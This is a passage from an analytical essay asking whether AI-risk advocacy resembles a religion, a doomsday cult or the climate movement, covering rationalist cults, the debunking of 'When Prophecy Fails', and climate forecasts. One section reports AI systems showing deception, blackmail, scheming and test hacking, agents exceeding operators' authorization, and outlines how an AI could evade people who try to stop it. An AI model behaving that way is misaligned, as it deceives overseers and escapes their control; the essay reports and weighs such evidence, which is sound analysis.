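Their argument that mistaken precautions usually do limited harm doesn't transfer to AI either. They say regulators soon notice the error and can reverse it, which is plausible for a label on a sweetener. But a long halt to AI could delay medical treatments for people who would die without them, and India's sterilizations show that people can't always undo what they did in response to a false alarm. On the other hand, nobody could correct the mistake of ignoring a true warning of extinction. A government has to weigh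 these possibilities for AI itself, and knowing the cost of relabelling saccharin won't help it much.

The forecasts of Baldwin, Ehrlich and von Foerster are closer in content to warnings about AI, since each predicted the end of civilization or humanity. All of them were wrong, but this is limited evidence because nobody has collected such forecasts systematically, and nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. Ehrlich's and von Foerster's mistakes are still informative, even without knowing how often such forecasts fail. Both extended a trend and underestimated how much people would change their behavior, with farmers growing more food and couples having fewer children.

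An advocate who extends a trend in AI capabilities should therefore explain why people won't adapt in time. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable system would hide its intentions and resist correction, which a wheat shortage or a polluted river can't do. If he is right, humanity's success with those problems is weak evidence that it would manage AI. That success is a much better guide if, as LeCun argues, progress will be gradual and mistakes correctable.

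## Is AI-risk advocacy like a religion or a doomsday cult?

Critics called Paul Ehrlich a false prophet, but the proof that his famine predictions were wrong came from death figures. Nobody has such figures for AI yet, and some people who doubt the warnings compare them to religion instead. They may mean that the story of an AI catastrophe resembles a religious apocalypse, that the people who tell it behave like a cult, or that those people believe it on faith.

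A group can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Quakers believe in God but don't behave like a cult, and a sales company can bully and isolate its staff without predicting the end of the world. The descriptions also have different consequences. If advocates believe in the danger on faith, their confidence gives nobody else a reason to share it. But the danger could still be real if they merely tell a familiar kind of story or live in unhappy communes.

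### The shape of the story

The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison in a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*. Early Jewish and Christian writers who felt alienated from the world expected God to end history, create a new world and give the dead perfect new bodies. Geraci found much the same promise in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which evolution takes God's place and people move their minds into machines. Moravec and Kurzweil were looking forward to this future, not warning people about it.

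Thelot, who draws on Geraci, divides such stories into six stages.

| Stage | In religious stories | In stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A cataclysm or a saviour is coming | Technology will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a last struggle | A superintelligence with the wrong aims threatens everyone |
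| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | Researchers give the machine human values |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, and endless life in digital form |

Few people believe all six parts, so the match is less close than it looks. The ideas of a flawed body, a promised escape and a digital paradise come from optimists, while the warnings of extinction come mainly from pessimists. A Stop AI protester can think that superhuman AI would kill people, and want nobody to build it, without believing in a digital paradise.

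Thelot concludes that these similarities make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because true warnings can fit the same pattern. The warning about the ozone layer, for example, began with polluted air and ended with a rescue by treaty.

Optimists can sound more religious than pessimists. An anthropologist who attended a transhumanist conference in Britain in 2016 heard one speaker call for technology to abolish suffering and others describe the Earth as disposable. When the anthropologist told the organizers that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like theology, they strongly denied it.

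In 2010 a member of LessWrong, the rationalists' web forum, called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. It might even torment digital copies of the dead. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and said that the post had done some readers psychological damage. Other members compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly doubting is so large, and some said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school.

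Roko's argument, that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help build it, resembles preaching about hellfire. But anyone who accepted the argument would have a reason to build superintelligence as fast as possible, which is the opposite of what AI-risk advocates want.

In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School argues that predictions of doom help the people building AI. Some Christians find talk of the end times reassuring, because it testifies to God's power and they believe they are on God's side. Similarly, he says, a story in which AI could kill everyone makes AI seem powerful, and usually some of us will be spared if we are faithful, or if engineers give the machines human values. Developers who accept this story conclude that they should spend more on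 AI.

That is a fair description of some developers, but it fits less well with one of the books Johnson discusses, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title also contains an "if", but in the book's argument the only way to survive is not to build the AI.

The parallel with religion covers both promises and warnings about AI, so it can't favour the optimists over the pessimists. At most it favours people who expect AI to be neither a saviour nor a destroyer. Sankar takes roughly this position when he contrasts the "machine god" with a practical technology that creates jobs. He still has to argue for it, because a less dramatic forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

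### What counts as a cult

The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guesses that people associate between five and ten traits with cults, including strong beliefs that set a group apart and a charismatic leader. When a group has three or four of the traits, he says, people begin to find it cult-like. By that standard many start-ups and new political parties would be in trouble. A more useful test looks at what a group does to its members:

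- Does a leader or inner circle override members' own judgment?
- Does the group cut them off from outsiders?
- Do they depend on it for work, housing, friendship and therapy all at once?
- Does it wear them down with threats, lost sleep or endless emotional sessions?
- Can they disagree, or leave, without losing everything?

Some groups connected with AI-risk advocacy do badly on this test. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's blog posts about clear thinking. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, spoke to ten people associated with such groups, including former partners and friends' relatives. These ties gave Brennan unusual access, but they also mean the essay isn't a detached investigation.

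| Group | Who had authority | Contact with outsiders | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival | One leader, who claimed special insight | The leader taught that outsiders acted from hidden selfish motives | Sexual boundary violations and coerced drug-taking, according to an interviewee |
| Leverage Research, a research organization | Many small teams, with no single culprit | Staff lived, socialized and dated within the group | Panic attacks, belief in demons and a split into hostile factions |
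| The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists | A blogger known as Ziz | Members cut off former friends | Links to six violent deaths |

Brennan judges the wider community much more favorably, calling it "remarkably functional" and describing a social life of mutual support and vegan-friendly barbecues. Yudkowsky avoids community organizing, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. His writings still attract some readers who want an authority to perfect their thinking and give them a role in saving the world, and these people are easy to exploit.

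Nobody has published a count of the members of these groups, so any figure for their share of AI-risk advocates is a guess. If there were six groups of 30 people, their 180 members would equal about 6 per cent of the more than 3,000 people who answered LessWrong's 2016 survey. Their share of AI-risk advocates is probably smaller, because many advocates, including Hinton and Bengio, didn't come to the subject through rationalist group houses.

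It isn't clear that 6 per cent would be unusual either. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Abusive workplaces and violent crimes are common enough, but few involve a theory about demons. To find out whether the rate is unusual, someone would have to count such groups in other communities of young people who share houses and strong convictions.

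Brennan does blame beliefs for some of the trouble. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the doctrines themselves did the damage, though academics often treat a cult's doctrines as excuses for control by other means. These doctrines were different from the claim that AI could cause extinction. Leverage had a theory of psychology, Black Lotus had a cynical view of human motives, and the Zizians had an obscure theory of decision-making that required them always to escalate when threatened.

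Fear of AI still mattered. A person who expects humanity to die soon may find it hard to care about becoming a nurse or a novelist, but most people lack the skills for AI safety research. Some attach themselves to any project that might help, and others spend hours in tense discussions of their own psychological failings, hoping to become useful.

The same belief helped Mike Blume, who was depressed and unemployed when he arrived at a rationalist house. In the mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

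Brennan thinks a group's health depends largely on whether it has tasks at which it can visibly fail. Groups that wrote code or published papers tended to stay sane, unlike those that mostly analysed each other's feelings. By this measure, METR, whose staff test AI models, is in a healthier position than a household that spends its nights discussing who will save the world.

### Do believers double down when a prophecy fails?

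Someone who calls AI-risk advocacy a doomsday cult may add that evidence won't change advocates' minds, because believers only become more fervent when a prophecy fails. The usual source for this claim is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. When no saucers came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

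According to the book, the followers had done little to win converts before that night but eagerly sought publicity afterward. The psychologists attributed this change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what one knows. They reasoned that new converts would reassure the believers that they had been right.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954 her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that none of them printed it, but a magazine printed it in September. Martin said that aliens had told her to spread the news, and the psychologists' own notes describe a "vigorous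 attempt" to convert five visiting teenagers.

The psychologists also influenced the group they were supposed to observe, and one of them, Riecken, helped produce the best-known evidence that belief can survive disproof. Martin's followers revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed them to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and urged him to keep the faith. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

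The group soon dissolved. In 1955 a UFO magazine reported that Martin said she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under another name, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Some of the original account still stands. The group did turn away most reporters before the date and telephone them afterwards, although Kelly suggests that members were first busy preparing to leave the planet and later tired of mockery. They believed the new message for at least a few days, and Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from aliens. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, but infers from their later silence that they had dropped the prophecy. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a passage from the news site The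 Debrief, which says that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research.

However, studies of other groups support Kelly. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group expecting a disaster found no lasting conviction or burst of recruiting when it didn't come. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed, and failed predictions reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Kelly also argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because collapsed groups are hard to find and study. Two of the five supposed survivors in one influential review had disintegrated immediately.

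So a critic can't assume that AI-risk advocates would cling to their belief after a failed prediction, but could fairly watch for it. If a group of advocates predicts a catastrophe by a certain year, the year passes without one, and the group announces without evidence that its campaign saved the world, it will be making the same kind of claim as the message about the cancelled flood.

### The messiah argument

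Some of the best criticism comes from people close to the movement. A post on the effective altruists' own forum compares the expected arrival of superintelligence with the coming of a messiah. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People who worry about AI say that a godlike being may arrive soon, and that humanity will enjoy heaven on earth if it prepares properly and perish if it doesn't.
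2. Humanity has heard many claims of this form.
3. Such claims are rarely correct.
4. So anyone who hears this one should begin by doubting it, and should want strong evidence about AI itself before believing it.

The post was meant to show people who worry about AI how they look to others, not to talk them out of worrying. Its author accepted that some readers had such evidence.

The comparison to religion fits the beliefs of only some AI-risk advocates. Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have described futures in which many AI systems gradually come to dominate the economy, without a single godlike machine. One reader suggested that this version gets less attention because it makes a worse story. If so, the public mostly hears the messianic version because people prefer to repeat it, which partly explains why AI-risk advocacy resembles a religion.

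Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them related to Judaism, Christianity or Islam. If most of these predictions come from a few related traditions, they are closer to a few methods failing repeatedly than to 200 independent failures. That is an excellent reason to ignore the next date that somebody works out from the Book of Revelation, but a weaker reason to ignore a forecast reached in another way.

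Whether such claims are rarely correct depends on which claims are counted, the same problem that arises in reference class tennis. One reader imagined an Aztec official in 1519 who hears that strangers have landed on the coast and that some priests take them for a returning god. Because the priests have been wrong about everything else, he dismisses the report, and the Spanish soon destroy his civilization. The official mistakenly judged the report by the priests' interpretation, even though scouts had seen the ships.

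Another reader pointed out that there have been many disasters in history, but very few cases in which people did the right things and got heaven on earth. If so, the messianic comparison counts more against AI optimists, who promise paradise, than against people who only predict disaster.

AI researchers also have a history of failed promises. A 1973 British report found widespread disappointment with what the field had achieved in 25 years, and an $850 million Japanese project begun in the 1980s had achieved little when it ended in 1992. This history is a reason for caution about predictions that superhuman AI will arrive by a particular year. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress.

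The remaining question is whether the evidence about AI is good enough to overcome the initial doubt. One effective altruist said he trusted his community's conclusions because its members think for longer, invite criticism and check how accurate their forecasts are. He thought they were clearly better at this than most people who expect the end of the world. They may be, but members of a sect would also say that they think harder than anyone else. Outsiders can't directly inspect how well a community thinks, so they have to look at what it got right.

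### Robes and beads

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, argued in an October 2016 talk that outward signs alone can justify suspicion. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), opens with physicists wondering in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. He calls this a legitimate concern. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so someone had to find out whether the reaction would sustain itself.

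He objects to warnings about superintelligence because nobody can do the equivalent calculation, not because he rejects every warning about the end of the world. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes him calling the idea "Religion 2.0" and "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about but impossible to test by experiment. He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that brings power as it grows, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. But people who can't persuade a cat still get it to the vet by other means, so the example shows that persuasion has limits, not that less intelligent creatures are safe from more intelligent ones.

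Cegłowski argues for judging by appearances in a passage reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily. He asks readers to imagine meeting people who say that a UFO is on its way and humanity must prepare. After an hour, their arguments seem unanswerable. But they wear strange robes and beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the readers' experience suggests that they are a cult. They also have a brilliant argument for ignoring that instinct, but Cegłowski advises trusting the instinct.

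This is sensible advice for anyone who can't check the argument. Most people have learned from experience that a convincing case can be wrong. Someone who changed their life whenever they lost an argument would soon be committed to beliefs that contradict each other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit with close ties to Yudkowsky, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply grants that a crankish appearance is some evidence against an idea, but it argues that this evidence can mislead. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly. Someone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost money, and would have done better to study the engineering.

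MIRI adds that assessing an argument well "screens off" outward signs, meaning that they then give you no further evidence about whether it is right. If a stranger in a filthy coat says that the bridge ahead has collapsed, you may doubt him because of the coat, but the coat no longer matters once you can see the bridge.

Cegłowski could reply that nobody has reached the river. A listener who assesses an argument about a machine that doesn't exist yet may be making the same mistake as the guest in the UFO compound. His position seems the stronger one as long as the case for danger consists mainly of reasoning, but it weakens as observable evidence is added to that case.

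The outward signs have also changed since 2016. Someone who applies Cegłowski's test today will still find group houses and talk of the end of the world, but because the test goes by appearances, they also have to count respectable figures like Hinton, Bengio and the AI firms' own employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

### What the systems have done

On 26 January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. One of the first things he asks readers to avoid is "doomerism", which he defines as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, as "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way".

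Amodei says that many people had thought soberly about the risks for years, but that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this helped cause a political backlash.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is trying to look moderate by attacking anyone who speaks too plainly or sounds too weird. He has a point, since the passage names nobody, and a reader can't check whether the people Amodei has in mind lacked evidence or were only tactless. Amodei's own language also has religious overtones, as when he describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" with a hugely better world on the other side.

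Amodei's criticism of the pessimists' reasoning is more useful than the label. The pessimists argue that AI systems train on many different tasks, that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and that a system will therefore learn to seek power in general. They conclude that a sufficiently capable system will take control of the world and may destroy humanity as a side effect. Amodei replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says it assumes that a system pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He also says that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about how those systems behave turn out to be wrong.

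Amodei still thinks the danger is real. Models already behave in ways their makers didn't intend, and some future behaviour may be destructive and persistent. In his view, the danger comes from a combination of intelligence, agency (acting independently), coherence (sticking to an aim) and poor control. He concludes that disaster isn't inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but that the risk isn't trivial to deal with. He admits that the sceptics may be right and says that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence, whereas people who hold a belief purely on faith don't usually say what evidence they are waiting for.

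This gives a way to test Sankar's claim, reported by Townhall, that the prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality". He is right that people were making them long before today's systems existed. But Amodei reports that AI systems have since shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking the software they were working in. He runs a company that sells AI and has an interest in how people see it, so his word alone shouldn't settle the matter, but there is other evidence. In documented incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) went beyond what their operators had authorized.

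If an agent oversteps its authority, its operators didn't fully control it, and it could act on its own in ways they hadn't approved. Those are two of the four ingredients on Amodei's list, so Sankar's claim is too strong. He could still reasonably say that the technical basis is too thin to support a forecast of extinction.

Much more would have to be true for AI to kill everyone. A system would need to pursue a harmful aim over a long period, not merely overstep while trying to finish a job. It would have to hide from people or defeat them when they tried to stop it, and have the means to kill billions of them. Humanity would also have to fail to learn enough from earlier accidents. An incident that operators notice and stop is mildly reassuring on that last point, although the record wouldn't include incidents that nobody noticed.

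The incidents are also weak evidence for choosing between LeCun's view and Yudkowsky's. Early jet engines failed often too, so LeCun can treat the incidents as faults that engineers will fix, while Yudkowsky can treat them as early signs that AI will resist correction. LeCun's view would gain support if such incidents became rarer as engineers worked on them, and Yudkowsky's would if they became more frequent and harder to detect as the systems became more capable.

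## Is it like the climate movement?

Both critics and supporters of AI-risk advocacy compare it to the climate movement, but they reach opposite conclusions. Critics assume the climate warnings were false and infer that the AI warnings are too. Supporters assume the climate warnings were right and that governments listened too late, and they want governments to listen sooner this time.

The Dossier's June 2026 article *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* uses the comparison to attack AI-risk advocacy. It describes a routine in which politicians and the media announce an imminent catastrophe, insist that only sweeping government action can prevent it, and keep asking for more power after the predicted dates have passed. It calls AI doomerism "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line", and points out that some of the same people have issued both warnings. Bill McKibben,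 whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* helped start the modern climate movement, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which keeps the Doomsday Clock, now lists AI beside nuclear war and climate change.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, uses the comparison to support the warnings about AI. At 18 he was furious with conservative climate deniers, and he now thinks his fellow progressives are treating AI the same way. He says they first claimed that it only imitates, then that it can't reason, then that no serious business uses it, and gave up each objection only when the evidence forced them to.

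Some climate campaigners compare the two causes to rank them. In *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟* ("Has AI surpassed climate change in threatening humanity with extinction?"), the reporter Chico Harlan quotes Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who complains that AI is taking everyone's attention while warming already kills people. The philosopher Toby Ord tells him that AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity.

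People can distrust warnings about climate change or AI without distrusting both. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website known for climate scepticism, argues that governments exaggerate the danger from climate change but dismiss the danger from AI.

### McKibben and the shared cast

McKibben explained in 2023 why he had signed. O'Brien of the Associated Press quoted him as saying that, since the world had ignored early warnings about the climate, people would be wise to "actually think this one through before it's all a done deal". The Dossier ends the quotation at "through", which makes it less clear that McKibben was talking about timing.

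He argues that ignoring an early warning can cause serious harm. That is a reason to examine the AI warning soon, but not to believe it, since people who ignored Ehrlich's early warning about famine turned out to be right.

McKibben is also a poor example of someone who moved to AI after running out of climate deadlines. O'Brien notes that he wrote about the dangers of AI about two decades earlier. In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, an interview about his book *Falter*, he says of the AI disaster scenarios, "Maybe they're true, maybe they're not." He worries more that AI might work exactly as its makers intend and leave human beings no longer the measure of meaning in the world.

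There is little other overlap between the people in the two movements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names climate scientists among the statement's hundreds of signatories, but gives more prominence to computer scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds it odd that the people who fear warming and the people who fear AI are almost entirely separate groups. The Bulletin tracks threats to civilization, so it would naturally list both warming and AI even if the two movements had little in common.

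The two movements do not share a demand for state control either. The 2023 statement proposed no remedy. Bregman wants governments to build their own expertise and negotiate treaties, but he opposes a moratorium because he thinks the work would move to autocracies.

Most of the data in The Dossier's article concerns jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff had warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and the article responds that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found a largely stable labour market. This is good evidence against the claim that AI has already put millions of people out of work, but it isn't evidence about extinction, because a system could be dangerous without having replaced many workers. Townhall's *Democratic Socialism Doomerism* (2026) has the same weakness. It accuses socialists of confusing data centres with the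 end of humanity, then answers the fear by explaining that newer cooling systems use less water.

### Comparing claims of the same kind

Comparing the two causes can mislead if it pairs a well-established claim about the climate with a speculative one about AI, or the reverse. The table separates three kinds of claim.

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A trend | Carbon dioxide and temperatures are rising | AI systems are completing longer tasks |
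| How the trend leads to harm | Physical models that scientists have tested against measurements | Arguments about what capable systems will aim at, and some incidents |
| The worst outcome | Human extinction, which few climate scientists expect | Human extinction, on which AI experts disagree |

In the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore stood on a lift to follow a graph of carbon dioxide up a giant screen. Bregman compares that graph with METR's graph of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By his figures, that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026.

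That trend is real but less secure than the carbon dioxide record. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, whereas thermometers remain reliable as the climate warms. Second Thoughts' 2023 blog essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* also lists measurement among the main differences between the causes, since nobody has an objective scale for AI's capabilities, let alone its risks.

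The larger difference is in how well the trend can be linked to the harm. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and can estimate a range of warming for a given amount of it. Nobody can convert 12 hours of programming into a probability that a system will escape control, so Bregman's graph can show that AI is becoming more capable but not that it will kill anyone. Harlan remarks that even the boldest forecasts of extinction often don't explain how it would happen. Bhattacharya and Bera, in *Our house is on fire* in the Indian newspaper Mint, call the mathematics behind the usual 10 to 25 per cent estimates unscientific, though they think such odds should be taken seriously.

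Neither AI nor climate change is certain to cause extinction, and the case is weaker for climate change. According to Second Thoughts' essay, there is no plausible way for warming to kill everyone. An activist who says it will goes well beyond the physics and can't cite the scientific agreement about warming as support.

### How far the experts agree

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is the main cause of warming. In 2021 Krista Myers and colleagues reported that 98.7 per cent of 153 confirmed climate experts held this view, as did about 91 per cent of Earth scientists in general.

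AI researchers agree far less about extinction. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. They answered before most of today's systems existed, so their opinions may have changed.

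The 98.7 per cent and 5 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. The first is the share of experts who accept an explanation of something that has already happened, while the second is a typical expert's estimate of the chance of something that hasn't. A closer comparison is a 2024 poll in which the Guardian asked climate scientists how much warming they expected this century. Of the 380 who replied, 77 per cent expected at least 2.5°C, which is still far more agreement than AI researchers show.

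Critics can therefore fairly say that AI-risk advocates have no scientific consensus behind them. But the survey also shows that it is wrong to say experts consider the danger imaginary. Nor is disagreement among experts reassuring in itself, just as it wouldn't reassure passengers if a typical aircraft engineer gave a new plane a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

### Gradual warming and sudden disaster

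Each extra tenth of a degree makes the effects of warming somewhat worse. Second Thoughts' essay suggests that most harms from AI, such as spam and automated crime, will also grow gradually. The exception is the point at which a system could escape human control, and nobody knows where that is.

The contrast isn't absolute. Climate scientists also worry about tipping points, temperatures beyond which some changes become irreversible, and an AI catastrophe could be slow. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes to Harlan a scenario in which the world automates one process after another until the whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong.

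The speed matters because a slow process gives people time to correct their forecasts and their behaviour. According to Harlan, scientists once thought the world might warm by 4°C above pre-industrial levels, and now expect 2.6°C on current policies and trends. *Climate change and longtermism* gives a similar figure, 2.7°C, with about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 4°C. It attributes the drop in expected warming partly to lower emissions and partly to better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to them.

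The 4°C forecast depended on how much people would emit, and they have since built a great deal of solar and wind power, partly because of the warnings, so it is not clearly another failed prophecy. A sudden loss of control over AI would not let people correct course repeatedly in this way, although the slower loss of control that Baum describes might.

### Exxon and the AI companies

In the climate dispute, fossil fuel companies gained from delay. Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) compares Anthropic with Exxon. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Exxon's scientists told its executives that burning more fossil fuel could have "potentially catastrophic" effects. One senior scientist thought humanity had five to ten years before it might face hard choices about energy. Exxon's executives later chose not to warn the public and funded a campaign to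 persuade people that the science was unsettled.

John Robson, in *Artificial insinuations*, rejects this story for both industries. He says the campaign consisted of a few newspaper advertisements, and that nobody hid anything, because scientists, politicians and even oil executives have talked about the climate for thirty years. He answers the charge of concealment but doesn't show that Exxon's scientists were mistaken. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found that most of the company's internal projections had been accurate.

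AI companies, like oil companies, have a lot to lose from strict rules, but they have behaved differently in public. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, though Meta's leaders did not. The equivalent would have been Exxon announcing in 1985 that oil might end civilization, then continuing to drill. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the effect on outsiders to hearing Boeing's head of safety tell passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

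Such an admission is harder to dismiss than a denial would be, even though alarm may help to sell AI. But the Exxon story gives only limited support to the AI warnings, because Exxon's scientists are famous for having been right. An employee who warned his company about a danger that never materialized would probably be unknown. The Exxon story therefore has the same flaw as the story about coffee, which is that somebody chose it because of how it ended.

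### Were the climate warnings false?

The hostile comparison depends on the climate warnings having failed. Townhall's writer refers to "years of dire predictions that never came close to coming true". The Dossier's writer says the predicted dates for ice-free Arctic summers, drowned cities and hundreds of millions of refugees have passed.

Some climate predictions with specific deadlines failed. In 2009, Al Gore told a climate conference that one researcher's models gave a 75 per cent chance that the Arctic could be completely free of ice in summer within five to seven years. Summer ice remained throughout that period. Critics also quote a deadline attributed to the activist Greta Thunberg.

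The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a different record. In 2013 it said the Arctic Ocean would likely be nearly ice-free in September before the middle of the century if emissions stayed very high. That date is still decades away. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5) without new controls on emissions. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, less than the central estimate, partly because emissions of some greenhouse gases grew less than the IPCC had assumed.

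In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections that scientists had made between 1970 and 2007, including several from the IPCC. Ten matched the temperatures that followed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

The IPCC has made serious mistakes too. Its 2007 report said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no proper scientific source. The IPCC admitted the error in 2010. Still, the critics' premise is false about the main temperature forecasts. In Palladium's version of the warning, the planet would become too hot for human life, but the IPCC never forecast that for this century.

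*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, explains how a careful finding can turn into a false deadline. Scientists had described many thresholds, at different temperatures and over very different periods, but after governments adopted 1.5°C of warming as a target, many people came to imagine it as the edge of a cliff. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost.

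The hostile comparison is useful on this point. If AI campaigners turn Coxon's remark about the end of the decade into a deadline, and 2030 arrives without a disaster, they will deserve the same criticism as Gore. The missed deadline wouldn't disprove the researchers' more cautious estimates, though many people would think it did.

The critics' premise is wrong, but that doesn't prove the supporters right. Climate scientists forecast temperatures fairly well because they had a tested physical theory and a long series of measurements. AI-risk advocates have neither, so the climate scientists' success isn't evidence for the advocates' forecast.

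### How environmentalism became partisan

Supporters have also looked to the climate movement for advice on tactics. The most detailed attempt is a report on why American environmentalism became partisan, written by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* summarizes the evidence that it didn't have to become partisan.

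In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Support then rose in both parties, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. It opened again in the 1990s as Republican support collapsed. On similar questions from the pollster Gallup, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. In a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries, seven had no significant gap, and the gap in the United States was almost twice as large as the next largest.

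Heninger blames particular decisions. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats such as Gore and neglected Republicans who might still have listened. Democrats then proposed an energy tax in 1993 that exempted favoured industries, and in 1997 the Clinton administration backed the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected. These defeats helped fossil fuel companies win over the Republican Party. Congress passed fewer major environmental laws afterwards, and presidents joined or left climate agreements depending on their party.

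AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* advises campaigners to make friends in both parties and to keep trying after one side begins to turn against them. It also advises them to avoid badly drafted bills, stay out of unrelated disputes such as abortion, and keep their factual claims separate from their policy demands. Heninger thinks that AI safety is now roughly where climate change was in the 1980s, but he warns against learning too much from a single case.

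*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* argues that even this one case doesn't show what Heninger says it does. The reviewer accepts that polarization happened, but finds little evidence that the movement's own choices caused it, or that Republicans would have responded to a different approach. Heninger ruled out other explanations and accepted the one that remained, which is a weak method for history. The reviewer suggests that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies may instead have had irreconcilable interests, and that the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

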